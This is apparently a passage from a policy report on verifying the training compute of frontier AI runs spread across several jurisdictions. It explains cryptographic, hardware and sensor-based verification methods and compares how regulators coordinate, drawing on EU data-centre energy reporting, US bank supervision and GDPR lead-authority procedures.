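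One version of the method has each provider process the names with its own secret number. The providers first turn every name into a number by a rule they both know. Each then raises these numbers to a secret power, divides by an agreed prime number and keeps only the remainder. Real systems use numbers so large that nobody can work backwards from the remainder, but small ones show the principle. Suppose the prime is 23, the developer's name becomes 4, the secret power is 3 for the provider in A and 5 for the one in C:

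- The provider in A calculates 4^3 = 64, which leaves a remainder of 18. It sends 18 to C, where the provider calculates 18^5 and gets a remainder of 3.
- The provider in C calculates 4^5 = 1,024, which leaves a remainder of 12. It sends 12 to A, where the provider calculates 12^3 and also gets 3.

The results agree because both are 4 raised to the power of 15, with the two providers' exponents applied in a different order. Different names would have given different results. If each provider returns its results in the order it received the numbers, the other can tell which of its own customers matched.

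The method finds only names that both providers write the same way, so it needs common company identifiers to match customers that rent through subsidiaries. A provider could also list companies that are not its customers to discover which of them its rival serves. To discourage this, each provider could commit to its list first, so an auditor can later check some entries against contracts. A match does not prove a joint training run, since the customer may have used the two sites for unrelated work.

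### Adding figures without revealing them

A secure sum computes the total of several parties' figures while keeping each figure secret. The invented run used 415 × 10^23 FLOP in A and 311 × 10^23 FLOP in each of B and C.

Each provider splits its figure into three shares. It picks two at random between 0 and 9,999, and chooses the third so that the three add up to its figure after dropping any multiple of 10,000. For example, the provider in A, whose figure is 415, picks 2,718 and 6,904, which add up to 9,622. Its third share is 793, which brings the total to 10,415, or 415 without the 10,000. Each provider keeps one share and sends one to each of the others.

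| Provider | Secret figure | Share held in A | Share held in B | Share held in C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 415 | 2,718 | 6,904 | 793 |
| B | 311 | 5,120 | 1,467 | 3,724 |
| C | 311 | 8,036 | 4,259 | 8,016 |
| Sum, without multiples of 10,000 | | 5,874 | 2,630 | 2,533 |

The providers then report the sums of the shares they hold. These add up to 11,037, and subtracting 10,000 gives the total of 1,037, or 1.037 × 10^26 FLOP. The run exceeds California's threshold, and no provider has disclosed its part. The provider in A has seen only 5,120 and 8,036 from the others, which are random numbers compatible with any figure. The method works as long as the true total is below 10,000.

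The total can reveal information about the providers' individual figures. If everyone learns it, the provider in A can subtract its own 415 and find that the other two account for 622. The providers in A and B could also pool their figures and calculate C's exactly. The three providers can reduce this risk by reporting their sums only to the authority. If there are only two providers, however, anyone who knows the total and one figure can calculate the other.

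Providers that cannot measure utilisation would have to add chip-hours instead, which total 72 million for the hypothetical run. Secure addition has been practical for many years and needs only ordinary computers. In January 2008, Danish farmers used a related system to trade sugar-beet contracts without revealing their individual bids.

### Proving a statement about hidden data

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone prove to a checker that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing anything else about the data. For example, a developer that has committed to a log could prove that the log's entries total more than 10^25 FLOP. This proof would take little compute because it requires only additions and a comparison. Proving that a developer ran a particular AI computation takes far more compute, because the proof has to cover the arithmetic inside the model.

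*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype in which a developer commits to the weights of a finished model. An auditor then chooses some texts, and the developer proves how well the committed model predicts them. Because the commitment comes first, the developer cannot tune the model to the auditor's texts. Producing a proof took 41–59 seconds for models with 1.1–1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Checking a proof took less than half a second. These times are for texts of 512 tokens and cover the model's main operations, which the researchers measured separately.

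An authority could use such proofs to test a model's performance without seeing its weights, then estimate its training compute from the results. The model's structure is public in this system, so the authority would also learn the number of parameters, one of the two inputs to the parameter formula. The other input, the number of training tokens, remains unproven because Liang and colleagues leave training out of the proof. Including it would be too slow. They report that an earlier system needed about 15 minutes to prove a single training step of VGG-11, an older image-recognition network.

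In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (June 2026), Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang try to make proofs of training practical. They cite an estimate from Baker and colleagues that existing methods would have an overhead of about 500,000 times. At that rate, the invented developer's 50,000 chips would need about 82,000 years to prove their 60-day run.

The three researchers propose that the developer prove only a random selection of training steps. Before training, the developer commits to the model's structure, the data and the starting weights. During training, the chips hash intermediate results at every step, and separate devices hash the messages that pass between machines. The auditor later chooses some steps, and the developer proves that it calculated them correctly.

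Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that this would add about 2–10% to the cost of training, and that a deployable proof of concept would take about 36 months. The design has 13 open problems, and nobody has tested it on a full training run. Most of the added cost, 1.6–8.2%, comes from making the chips repeat calculations exactly. The researchers derive that range from a model with 7 billion parameters on eight H100s. They estimate that hashing would add 0.5–1.5% with an optimised program. A simpler program would add 1.6–3.3%, and the total could then reach 11.5%. These totals exclude the cost of generating the proofs.

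The design also excludes mixture-of-experts models, reinforcement learning and training in more than one data centre. It would therefore not cover the invented run, which is spread over three jurisdictions.

### False entries and independent measurements

These methods can prove that records agree or that nobody has altered them, but not that the records were true when they were made. If the provider in C enters 200 instead of 311 in the secure sum, the total comes to 926 and the run appears to stay below 10^26 FLOP. A party can commit to a false bill as easily as a true one, and a zero-knowledge proof could confirm that false entries add up correctly. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues recognise that a developer could even invent a consistent set of commitments for computation that never took place, so their design includes devices on the network that the developer doesn't control.

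Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification: security features in chips, network taps, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Each could in principle verify compliance on its own, so the others could still work if one failed. Whistleblower programmes and interviews need no new technology, but their success depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are to the company. Chips, taps and sensors can supply evidence even if no employee reports anything.

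### Signed chip logs

A chip could count its own operations and sign the result. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that Nvidia's H100 already has counters for operations, memory use and power. The chip also carries a secret key, installed at the factory, which it can use to sign statements about the software it is running. If the count were trustworthy, an authority could check utilisation without asking the developer.

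The existing counters are not trustworthy enough for this, because Nvidia designed them to find faults and software can reach them through the chip's firmware. Ansari considers adapting them the cheapest option but the weakest against a dishonest owner. A stronger design would enclose the chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that monitors everything going in and out. Ansari cites an estimate that such mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to reach enough chips. Security features also have to work across thousands of chips at once. An earlier study cited by Ansari found that Nvidia's protected mode did not yet support several GPUs working together, though Nvidia had suggested its next generation would.

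Owners might have to replace chips that lack these features. Taps and sensors avoid this problem because inspectors can add them to existing data centres.

### Network taps

A network tap copies the data passing through a cable. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a June 2026 working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), uses taps as the main source of evidence for agreements between rival states. Its author, Naci Cankaya, proposes the following procedure:

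1. Taps cover every link between a group of servers and the outside. They hash the data and send only the hashes to the checking side.
2. The operator of the data centre receives the same hashes and recalculates them from its own copy of the data. This assures it that the taps are not leaking secrets.
3. The checking side later selects some hashes at random. The operator brings the matching data into an isolated auditing room inside its own facility.
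4. At least three separate computers check the data against the hashes and repeat the computation. The operator trusts one of them, the checking side another and a third party the last.
5. If the computers agree, they release a short answer in a format that both sides have accepted beforehand. If they disagree, nothing leaves the room and an investigation begins.

The operator fails the check if it cannot produce data that match a selected hash. Deleting embarrassing data does not help it pass, because the hashes still show that something went through the cable.

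Training is harder to tap than inference. A few hundred chips can serve a model on their own, so taps around that group capture the requests and answers. In a training run, thousands of chips exchange far more data. The taps must either surround the entire cluster or copy the traffic on its much faster internal network, and engineers don't yet know whether they can do that reliably.

Taps could also link the sites in A, B and C without anyone reading the traffic between them. If the taps at both ends hashed the data in the same form, an authority could match the hashes of data leaving A with those of data arriving in B.

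### Power sensors

A sensor on a chip's power supply can test whether the chip is doing the declared kind of work. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded 23.4 hours of current from one Nvidia H200. A program trained on recordings of permitted work, in which the chip was serving a model or idle, flagged anything different, so it needed no examples of hidden training.

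The program flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second periods that contained training, even when Kimpson disguised the training in any of five ways. In continuous operation, it detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted work, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

Kimpson also describes two earlier studies in which programs learned from labelled examples of training and other work. The programs reached 97% and 98% accuracy, but the detection rate fell against some unfamiliar disguises, to 43% in one study and to between 48% and 88% in the other. An additional test in the latter study raised the detection rate to at least 98%.

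Kimpson's program relies on an honest recording of permitted work. When he left idle time out of the recording, the alarm sounded almost constantly on an idle chip, so inspectors would notice that mistake. If the operator secretly trains a model during the recording, the program can learn to classify training as permitted work and raise no alarm. Inspectors can check for this by running a known training job, but this test does not expose every corrupted recording.

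The results may not apply to a large data centre. Kimpson used a model with only 168 million parameters and did not test an operator that adapts its disguise to the program. At one false alarm every 8.8 hours per chip, the hypothetical developer's 50,000 chips would produce about 136,000 a day, although that rate is unreliable because it is based on a single alarm.

The sensor does not count operations, so it cannot supply a utilisation figure for the 60-day run. It would be more useful for checking the 28 million chip-hours that the developer attributes to serving customers, because the main suspicion there is that some of the chips were training an undeclared model.

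### Re-running random segments

An auditor can test a declared training run by repeating parts of it. The developer saves the weights at the end of each segment of training and records the data used in that segment. The auditor loads one saved version, repeats the training up to the next, and compares the result with the version the developer saved. If 1% of the segments are false, repeating 300 chosen at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one.

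The time and storage needed depend on the length of the segments. The invented run took 72 million chip-hours. The table assumes that the auditor has 72 chips of the same kind and that each works as fast as the chips in that run did. The model's 10^12 parameters take up 2 terabytes in 16-bit form (a petabyte is 1,000 terabytes).

| Segments in the run | Chip-hours to repeat 300 | Time on 72 chips | Storage for all saved weights |
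|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2.16 million | 3.4 years | 20 petabytes |
| 100,000 | 216,000 | 4 months | 200 petabytes |
| 1,000,000 | 21,600 | 12.5 days | 2,000 petabytes |

Short segments make the audit quick but require enormous storage. The developer could instead save the weights less often and, when the auditor asks for a missing version, recreate it by repeating the training from the last save before it.

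Repeating a computation to check it works only if the repetition is exact. This is difficult because chips round their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum. The MIRI working paper proposes that the developer record the type of chip, the software, how the work was divided among the chips and how many inputs were processed together. The auditor could then reproduce the original order of the arithmetic, even on other hardware.

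Successfully repeating the recorded training shows that it would produce the declared model and confirms how many operations it required. Converting those operations into chip-hours for compute accounting would still require a measured utilisation.

### What exists in 2026

Ansari rates 20 hardware mechanisms on a scale from deployable to speculative. Cloud billing records, building-level power monitoring and physical inspections are deployable now, while chip metering and proofs of training still need research. Commitments and secure sums need no special hardware, so providers could apply them to their bills as soon as they agreed on a format.

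The table separates what researchers and companies have built from what remains a proposal.

| Method | Built or demonstrated | Still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-knowledge proofs | Proof of one pass of 2,048 tokens through a model with 13 billion parameters, in 803 seconds on one GPU | Proof of a large training run, using the same arithmetic as the chips |
| Signed chip logs | Counters and signing keys in current chips | Counters that a dishonest owner cannot manipulate |
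| Network taps | Commercial taps, such as those on the Deutsche Börse's trading network | Taps that two hostile parties both trust; a complete system with an auditing room |
| Power sensors | Detection of hidden training on single GPUs | Tests on large clusters and against operators that adapt |
| Re-running | Exact reproduction of inference by a model with 4 billion parameters | Routine repetition of segments from a large training run |

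Slow proof methods can still be useful for checking a sample of requests. The MIRI working paper calculates that one GPU could produce about 108 proofs a day at the speed in the table, so 100 GPUs in a fleet of 200,000 could check nearly 11,000 customer requests a day. If every proof succeeded, the verifier could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of requests broke the rules. For a model 100 times larger, the same assurance would take about 1,000 GPUs. The calculation covers inference and assumes the requests come from a complete list, so this sampling would not reveal a training run on chips outside the system.

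The MIRI paper aims for equipment that inspectors could install within weeks or months and that costs less than 10%, ideally less than 1%, as much as the hardware it monitors. These are requirements for a future system, and the paper is a draft that asks other specialists to find its mistakes. Baker and colleagues expect operators to be able to get around chip features, taps and sensors until research has made substantial progress.

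### Surveillance and control

Equipment that verifies how companies use computing power could also help a government watch or control the people who depend on that computing power. Baker and colleagues warn that unrestrained verification could expose sensitive information, hinder innovation and concentrate power.

The MIRI design shows how verification could expand beyond its original purpose. Its taps cover every request and answer, and its auditing computers can run new programs on old data. States could therefore check compliance with rules they have not yet written, but a government could also search years-old conversations for political opponents. The paper's examples of rules include a list of forbidden uses, such as fraud and covert influence campaigns, and enforcing it would require examining what customers asked a model to do. Sensors raise a smaller version of the same concern,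 because researchers have reconstructed the structure of AI models from the electromagnetic signals that GPUs emit.

Some proposals would also have chips stop working unless an authority regularly renews their licence. Whoever issued the licences could then shut down data centres in another country. Ansari expects many states to find this unacceptable. Proposals to divide this power among several jurisdictions exist only as concepts.

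Baker and colleagues would limit verification to projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months, which leaves out most researchers and companies. They would also vet taps and sensors thoroughly, use methods that protect confidential data, and require several parties to approve any enforcement through the chips. In the MIRI design, the data never leave the operator's facility, and the operator sees every message that leaves. The auditing computers could be set to run only programs that both sides had signed. Even a deliberate malfunction can reveal one bit of information, so the two sides would agree on how many faults to tolerate.

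Rival states might accept a system in which both must sign off on each new program, because each can refuse a program and gains information about the other. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) argue in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* that verification could give each country more confidence that the other is keeping shared safety commitments. A company has much less power to refuse its own government, which could require it to approve a new program as a condition of doing business. Requiring both signatures would then give the company little protection, and the law would have to limit what the government may ask.

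To check a compute declaration, an authority needs a limited set of records: chip counts, chip-hours, utilisation and evidence of which jobs were training. It can obtain most of these without reading anyone's conversations. Recording every customer request would be hard to justify for this purpose alone.

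## How administration by many bodies fails, and what corrects it

An authority that needs only chip counts, chip-hours, utilisation and evidence of training still depends on other bodies to collect those records and pass them on. In the invented case, a regulator in A can check the whole run only if its counterparts in B and C have obtained the right returns, judge them by a similar standard and answer when it asks. This can go wrong in five ways:

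- Missing returns: a company that should report does not, and the receiving body fails to notice or to follow up.
- Uneven strictness: two authorities apply the same rule to the same facts and reach different results.
- Activity between remits: each body covers its own part, but nobody has the task of looking at the whole.
- Choice of a lenient authority: a company arranges its business so that the mildest authority is responsible for it.
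- Unresolved discrepancies: two records disagree, and nobody has a duty to find out why.

### Missing returns in EU energy reporting

The EU's energy reporting for data centres is the closest existing parallel to compute declarations that pass through many bodies. The Energy Efficiency Directive requires yearly reports from data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment. Operators report through a national scheme if their member state has one, and otherwise directly to a European database. The first data, covering 2023, were due in the database by 15 September 2024.

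Three contractors (EY, the Austrian Institute of Technology and the Borderstep Institute) examined the first round in the European Commission's *Assessment of the energy performance and sustainability of data centres in EU* (2025). The report does not represent the Commission's official position. The contractors counted returns from 770 data centres, or 35% of an estimated 2,199. The table shows some differences between member states.

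| Member state | Estimated data centres | Data centres that reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 456 | 335 | 73% |
| France | 264 | 133 | 50% |
| Netherlands | 192 | 85 | 44% |
| Spain | 165 | 42 | 25% |
| Ireland | 123 | 18 | 15% |
| Italy | 178 | 23 | 13% |
| Sweden | 103 | 7 | 7% |
| Romania | 59 | 0 | 0% |
| Czechia | 50 | 0 | 0% |
| All 27 states | 2,199 | 770 | 35% |

Without Germany, the EU's share falls to 25%. Six states contributed no usable data, and five others contributed only one or two sites each. Estonia, one of the six, sent ranges instead of exact numbers for three sites, so the contractors could not include them.

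The 35% is a poor measure of how many operators obeyed the law. Its denominator, an estimated 2,199 sites, relies partly on a directory that operators join voluntarily, and it includes sites too small to have a duty to report. Of the 770 sites that reported, 608 were above 500 kilowatts, but the contractors found no count of all the sites above that size. No member state could say how many data centres it had in total. Compute authorities should worry more about this gap than about the percentage, because without a list of who should report, they cannot tell whether a company that filed nothing had anything to declare.

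The returns also contained many errors. The contractors classed 76.8% of the participating sites as reliable, which is probably too high. They found that 183 sites gave no plausible figure for hours of operation at full load (some reported more hours than there are in a year), so at most 76.2% of the 770 sites had no faults in their returns.

A few errors can also distort a total. The average site reported 17,075 kilowatts of installed computing equipment but used only 19.8 million kilowatt-hours, enough to run that equipment at full power for about 13% of the year. The median site reported 1,287 kilowatts. If the operator of a single 11-megawatt site entered watts instead of kilowatts, the average would rise by about 15,000 kilowatts, nearly the whole difference between the average and the median.

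In the Netherlands, 104 sites reported in 2025, 24 more than the year before, according to the Uptime Institute's *Incomplete data threatens effectiveness of EED* (2025). But 27% of them left out their energy use, and those sites had 48% of the floor space. Counting forms would therefore overstate how complete the Dutch data are. The Uptime Institute's *Coverage and quality concerns persist in EU's EED data* (2026) adds that worries about confidentiality compromised the second round of reporting across the EU.

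The reported EU-wide total is also low. The Commission put it at 20.7 terawatt-hours for 2025, up 26% in a year, according to Dnews' *Η Κομισιόν κατηγορείται ότι αποκρύπτει τις περιβαλλοντικές επιπτώσεις των data centers*, relaying a Politico report. That is 30% of the International Energy Agency's estimate of about 68 terawatt-hours for 2024, cited in The Brussels Times' *EU eyes tighter control on data centre power as demand surges*, though the two figures may cover different years and different sizes of site. Some of the 26% increase may come from additional returns.

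To correct missing returns, an authority needs a list of every company that should report, drawn from records those companies do not control, such as grid connections, building permits and chip deliveries. Each company on the list should send either a return or a signed statement that it has nothing to report by a fixed date, and the authority can then pursue any that send neither. If a national body fails to collect its returns, companies should be able to file directly with the common database. The EU allows this only where no national scheme exists, so a failing scheme can be worse than none because it still prevents direct filing.

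The database could also catch some errors as operators enter them. Simon Hinterholzer of the Borderstep Institute recalls sites that reported higher energy use for their computing equipment than for the whole building, and he wants the system to flag such entries immediately, according to Techzine's *New EU rules stall due to lack of data center data*.

In September 2026 the Commission proposed a rating scheme in which the database would generate a public label for each site at the end of every reporting period. The National Law Review's *European Commission Advances Data Center Sustainability Ratings* (2026) reports that a site would get an A for energy efficiency if its total energy use is at most 1.15 times that of its computing equipment. The first labels should appear in 2027. They may prompt operators to file missing returns, because customers could see which sites have no label, but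 an efficiency ratio does not show how many chip-hours a site supplied.

### Uneven strictness among bank supervisors

Authorities may judge the same returns differently, even when the returns are complete. The best evidence comes from American banks that hold a state charter. Each is supervised by its state's banking department and a federal agency, either the Federal Reserve or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). Under a 1994 law, the two supervisors could alternate examinations of a healthy bank every 12 or 18 months, depending on its size. Both rate banks from 1 (sound) to 5 (in severe trouble), based on six components such as capital and management.

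Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2013), in *Inconsistent Regulators*, used this rotation as a natural experiment, studying examinations from 1996 to 2010. The turns follow a fixed schedule, so neither supervisor should systematically find the bank in worse condition. A consistent difference between their ratings of the same bank therefore comes from the supervisors.

Federal examiners downgraded banks about twice as often as state examiners, who partly reversed this by upgrading banks more often. The difference was largest for the management component, which depends most on the examiner's judgement. Banks also reported more bad loans, more capital and lower profits under federal supervision, and some of these changes began shortly before the federal examiners arrived. If banks prepare for the tougher examiner in this way, the true difference in strictness is larger than the measured one.

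States with more lenient supervisors had more bank failures and more banks that could not repay the government aid they received in the financial crisis. This evidence is weaker, because nobody assigned lenient supervisors to states at random. Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues found that local unemployment was the strongest predictor of leniency, and a weak economy can itself cause banks to fail. They wrote in a 2013 draft that inconsistency "adversely impacts" the effectiveness of regulation, but in the published paper (2014) only that it "may" do so.

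The researchers attribute the leniency to state supervisors' concern for the local economy and to a lack of money and skilled staff. They found no support for corruption as an explanation, including supervisors' hopes of jobs at the banks. AI authorities could be lenient for the same reasons. For example, if a data centre is important to jurisdiction C's economy, the authority there may accept a doubtful utilisation figure that an authority elsewhere would question.

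The bank supervisors disagreed even though they used the same scale, and different definitions of training compute would add to the problem. To find such disagreements, AI authorities would have to examine the same cases, because there are only a few dozen large developers, too few for ordinary statistics on the authorities' decisions to be of much use. If one authority challenges 10% of declarations and another 20%, each needs about 200 cases for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

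Authorities could instead give all their examiners the same invented file, with known errors in it, and compare the results. They should also agree on how many real records each will sample. Two authorities could examine each of the largest declarations at the same time. Agarwal and colleagues found that supervision became more lenient when two supervisors took turns examining instead of both overseeing at once.

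### Activity that falls between remits

Even strict, well-funded authorities can miss activity that none of them has to examine. This happens in the EU's energy data, where 54% of the reporting sites are colocation data centres, which supply space, power and cooling to tenants that own the servers. The European Commission's contractors explain that the operator may have no access to the tenants' data, or a contract may forbid it to pass the data on. The operator then files a report without the data, and the tenants may not file one at all. The contractors also suspect that the common measure of server capacity does not capture the performance of GPU-based servers, the type most relevant to AI.

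Responsibilities can also be split within one institution. The Commission's energy department is responsible for the data-centre database, while the AI Office supervises AI models. The contractors worked for the energy department but received the data only on a "need to know" basis, after signing a confidentiality declaration. They saw no company names and only the country of each data centre. With the same access, an analyst at the AI Office could not tell which sites a developer had used.

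Outsiders know even less. A rule adopted in 2024 prohibits the European Commission and national governments from publishing data on individual data centres, as Dnews reports. For Lighthouse Reports' *Data Centre Silence* (2026), journalists requested such data in all 27 member states. Many authorities refused because they considered it confidential or did not have it, according to TechRadar's *Most data centers are still refusing to say how much water*. Even in the Netherlands, one of the more open countries, only 44 of 186 large data centres had public figures for electricity use.

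One remedy for split activity needs no shared database. Suppose n authorities each see one part of a run that exceeds a threshold T. At least one part must exceed T/n, because otherwise the total could not exceed T. Each authority can therefore ask the others about any part above T/n. For the invented run, the three authorities would ask about any part above 10^26 ÷ 3 ≈ 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP. The part in A is 4.1 × 10^25 FLOP, so A's authority would have to contact B and C, even though its part is far below the threshold.

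This rule produces many queries about runs that turn out to be small. A developer can also weaken it by splitting a run across more jurisdictions. If the developer uses ten, the authorities would have to ask about parts as small as 10^25 FLOP. If it uses a country outside the group, the rule no longer guarantees that anyone will ask.

The remedy for divided institutions is a legal right for one body to ask another a narrow question. The AI Office might send the energy department the address of a declared site and ask whether the site's electricity use is consistent with 15,000 chips. The department could answer yes or no without handing over the site's file.

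### Choosing an authority, and the lead authority in data protection

American banks can partly choose their supervisors. A bank with a national charter has a federal supervisor, while one with a state charter has the two described above. JPMorgan Chase, for example, moved its main bank from a national to a state charter and back during the years of the study. Agarwal and colleagues found that banks' decisions to enter or move to a state were related to how lenient that state's supervisors were compared with the federal ones. Banks may also choose state charters for their lower fees and simpler applications.

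An AI developer can choose where to put its headquarters, rent its chips and keep its records. Within the EU, the choice matters less for the AI Act's duties on models because only the Commission can enforce them. Under EU data protection law, however, a company's location determines which national authority takes the lead.

Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company active in several member states normally deals with one lead authority, in the country where it has its main EU establishment. The Irish Data Protection Commission has led many of the largest cases because Meta, Google and TikTok have their main EU establishments in Ireland. The lead authority investigates and sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned, which have four weeks to object. If the lead authority rejects an objection, the case goes to the European Data Protection Board, which consists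 mainly of the national authorities. The board has one month to decide, or two in complex cases, and a little longer if it cannot reach a two-thirds majority. The lead authority must then adopt a final decision within another month.

Objections have changed fines considerably. The Irish authority began investigating the messaging service WhatsApp in December 2018 and circulated a draft two years later, proposing a fine of €30–50 million. Other authorities objected, the board required a reassessment, and the fine in September 2021 was €225 million. In a later case, about Meta's transfers of data to the United States, the Irish draft contained no fine. The board required one, and the 2023 fine was €1.2 billion. A larger fine is not necessarily more accurate, but these cases show that the choice of lead authority would have mattered a great deal if nobody else could have intervened.

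Most of the GDPR's deadlines began only when the lead authority produced a draft, so they did not limit how long the draft could take. In the WhatsApp case, the draft took two years and the remaining steps took about nine months. The EU has since adopted *Regulation (EU) 2025/2518*, which will apply from April 2027. It gives the lead authority 15 months to prepare a draft, with up to 12 more in complex cases. Simpler cases should take 12 months. The lead authority must also send the other authorities an early summary of the key issues. Nobody can yet know whether authorities will meet these limits.

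Fifteen months would be slow for compute declarations. The invented run takes 60 days, so a developer could train and release several models before a draft appeared. A lead authority for compute would need shorter deadlines that start when another authority reports a mismatch. The group could also limit the developer's choice of lead authority by assigning the case to the jurisdiction where the developer has the most chips, instead of the one where it has its headquarters. The developer could still move its chips, but that costs more than moving a legal address.

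### Discrepancies that nobody must resolve

Comparing records helps only if someone follows up the differences. For the first round of energy reporting, the Uptime Institute's figures imply 80 Dutch returns, while the Commission's contractors counted 85. Estimates of the number of data centres in the Netherlands range from 184 to 289. Late returns and varying definitions may explain these gaps. Five missing sites would hardly affect energy statistics, but if they were AI clusters, each might be large enough to train a model above the EU threshold.

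The authorities themselves can also disagree. Washington Mutual, an American savings bank with about $300 billion in assets, had two supervisors, the Office of Thrift Supervision and the FDIC. Its collapse in September 2008 was the largest bank failure in US history. According to Agarwal and colleagues, a congressional investigation largely blamed the collapse on delayed corrective action, which resulted from the two supervisors' inconsistent oversight. A second supervisor helps little if nobody has to settle its disagreements with the first.

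A group of compute authorities could adopt a procedure like this one, in which the periods are only illustrative:

1. The authority that finds a mismatch enters it in a list that all members can see, with the two records and the difference in chip-hours.
2. The authority where the disputed chips are located becomes responsible for the case. It has 30 days to obtain an explanation and to decide whether the cause is a definition, an error or an omission.
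3. If another authority disagrees, a panel from members that are not involved decides within a further 30 days.
4. Until then, all members use the figure that gives the developer more duties.

Suppose the invented developer leaves C out of its declaration, but the provider there reports its chip-hours. Under the fourth step, the authorities would provisionally treat the run as above 10^26 FLOP. An honest developer could end this treatment quickly by showing what the chips in C did. Because the treatment would continue until then, a dishonest developer would gain nothing by delaying. To avoid imposing duties over trivial differences, the authorities could open a case only when the difference exceeds the normal error for chip-hours, which was about 15% in the earlier example.

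### Four arrangements compared

Authorities can divide the work in several ways. They can have one body hold everyone's records in a central register, or assign each developer to a lead authority. They can also each keep their own records in a shared format and answer one another's queries. Under mutual recognition with peer review, each authority accepts the others' checks, and reviewers from other authorities test the quality of those checks.

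| Arrangement | Who opens a query | By when | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central register | Staff of the register | 30 days after the reporting deadline | The central body |
| Lead authority | The lead authority, or another member through it | Draft within 15 months; objections within four weeks | The lead authority, or a board of all members if an objection stands |
| Shared format with queries | Any authority that finds a mismatch | Answer within one month | Each authority for its own territory, or a panel if they disagree |
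| Mutual recognition with peer review | Peer reviewers, or an authority that doubts a result | At a yearly review, or within 30 days for a specific doubt | The authority that made the original check; the others can stop recognising its work |

The deadlines for a lead authority follow the GDPR and its reform. The one-month limit for answering queries also comes from the GDPR, which requires national authorities to answer one another's requests within a month. If an authority misses that deadline, the authority that asked may take provisional measures on its own territory. The deadlines for the other two arrangements are illustrative.

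Staff at a central register would find the omission of C soonest, but only if the provider there reports to them. A central register can still lack data. The European energy database, which is already central, had no usable data from six countries after its first round of reporting.

A lead authority gives the developer one contact and one set of questions. But if the lead authority in A accepts the declaration without C and opens no case, the authority in C has no draft to object to. The authority in C therefore needs the right to open a case itself, as in the procedure above.

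With a shared format, the authority in A can ask C directly, but only if it suspects that C holds a relevant record. It could instead ask all members whether they hold any record of the developer or its subsidiaries, though this would not reach countries outside the group.

The rotation of American bank examiners is an example of mutual recognition. Federal agencies accept state examination reports in place of their own. Each agency decides for itself which reports are good enough, based on the type of report, the state department's budget and whether the Conference of State Bank Supervisors (CSBS) has accredited the department. CSBS (2012) describes itself as the professional association of the state officials who charter and regulate these banks, so the state supervisors' own association accredits their departments.

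Accreditation did not make the ratings consistent. An authority can have enough staff and good procedures and still judge leniently, so peer reviewers should re-decide a sample of its past cases without seeing the original results. Mutual recognition also does little about activity split among several authorities, because they can accept each other's correct checks of the parts without anyone checking the total.

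A shared format with queries may be the easiest arrangement to start with, since the records stay where they are and no country has to accept another's judgement. It would still need the panel for disputes and laws that allow authorities to answer each other's queries.

### The case for a central register

The argument for a central register has three premises:

1. Only a combined view of the records reveals activity split among several places.
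2. Combining the records requires one body to hold them all.
3. That body will act on what it sees.

An authority needs a combined view of the records to calculate a run's total, but not to suspect that a developer has split the run. A single authority may have reason to ask if it sees a part larger than T/n, heavy data traffic to another site, or payments to an unknown provider in the developer's accounts. Supporters of a register can reply that these signs help only if an official notices them and a counterpart cooperates, whereas a register would add up the parts automatically.

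Simple totals don't require one body to hold all the records, since a secure sum can produce them without showing anyone the individual figures. An investigation comes closer to requiring it, because someone has to compare contracts, dates and serial numbers that may not match. Even then, an authority needs to combine only the records for that case. A small central index could list which authority holds records on which company, without any quantities. An official in A who looked up the developer would learn that C had a file and could ask for it. The index would still be sensitive, because it would reveal where each company rents computing power.

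The evidence on whether a central body would act is mixed. Federal bank examiners were stricter than state examiners, which the researchers attribute to federal examiners caring less about local conditions and having better resources. This suggests that a central body would resist local pressure better. But the Commission has a central energy database and still cannot give a complete total.

Companies can also put pressure on a central body. Dnews reports that the rule against publishing data on individual sites followed lobbying by large technology companies, which cited commercial interests. The EU also wants to triple its data-centre capacity, according to the European Commission's *EU takes steps to rate and set minimum standards for data centres* (2026), so the institution that collects the data has a reason to keep the industry's goodwill. If companies capture one of several authorities,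 the others may notice, but nobody else can check the decisions of a captured authority that holds all the records.

Security is another objection to a central register. Suppose any holder has a 5% chance of a serious data breach in a given year, and breaches are independent. With three separate holders, each keeping a third of the records, the chance of at least one breach is 1 − 0.95^3, or 14%, and the chance that all the records are exposed is 0.05^3, or one in 8,000. With a central register, the chance that all the records are exposed is 5%. The average share of records exposed is the same in both cases, but breaches of a central register would be rarer but larger. It would also attract more capable attackers, because a list of every large AI cluster and its users is more valuable than a third of one.

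The objection about concentrated power concerns lawful uses as well as leaks. A government with a complete register could see which companies are short of computing power and use that to favour some or put pressure on others. Rules can limit this by requiring officials to record every search, get a second authority's approval for large downloads and delete old entries. These rules offer little protection if the same government can change them.

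Opponents of a register also argue that separate holders provide independent checks, but this is true only when some of their records overlap. If three authorities each have a 50% chance of noticing a false declaration, the chance that at least one notices is 1 − 0.5^3, or 87.5%. That figure holds only if all three examine the same declaration and have evidence that could expose it. In the invented case, each authority sees the bills for its own part, so only the authority in C has evidence of the missing chips. For all three to check the declaration, each would need the developer's full declaration and the providers' totals from all three places.

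A central body appeals partly because people want common rules, but that question is separate from who holds the records. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes an American debate about common rules. Matt Schruers, head of a technology industry association, warned that states could define AI products differently and called for a consistent national standard. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center questioned whether federal agencies had enough expertise and coordination, and thought a more unified structure could help. Doug Fiefia, a Utah state legislator, wanted states to remain free to try different approaches. For compute, a single definition and reporting form would meet much of Schruers's concern, and many authorities could still hold the records.
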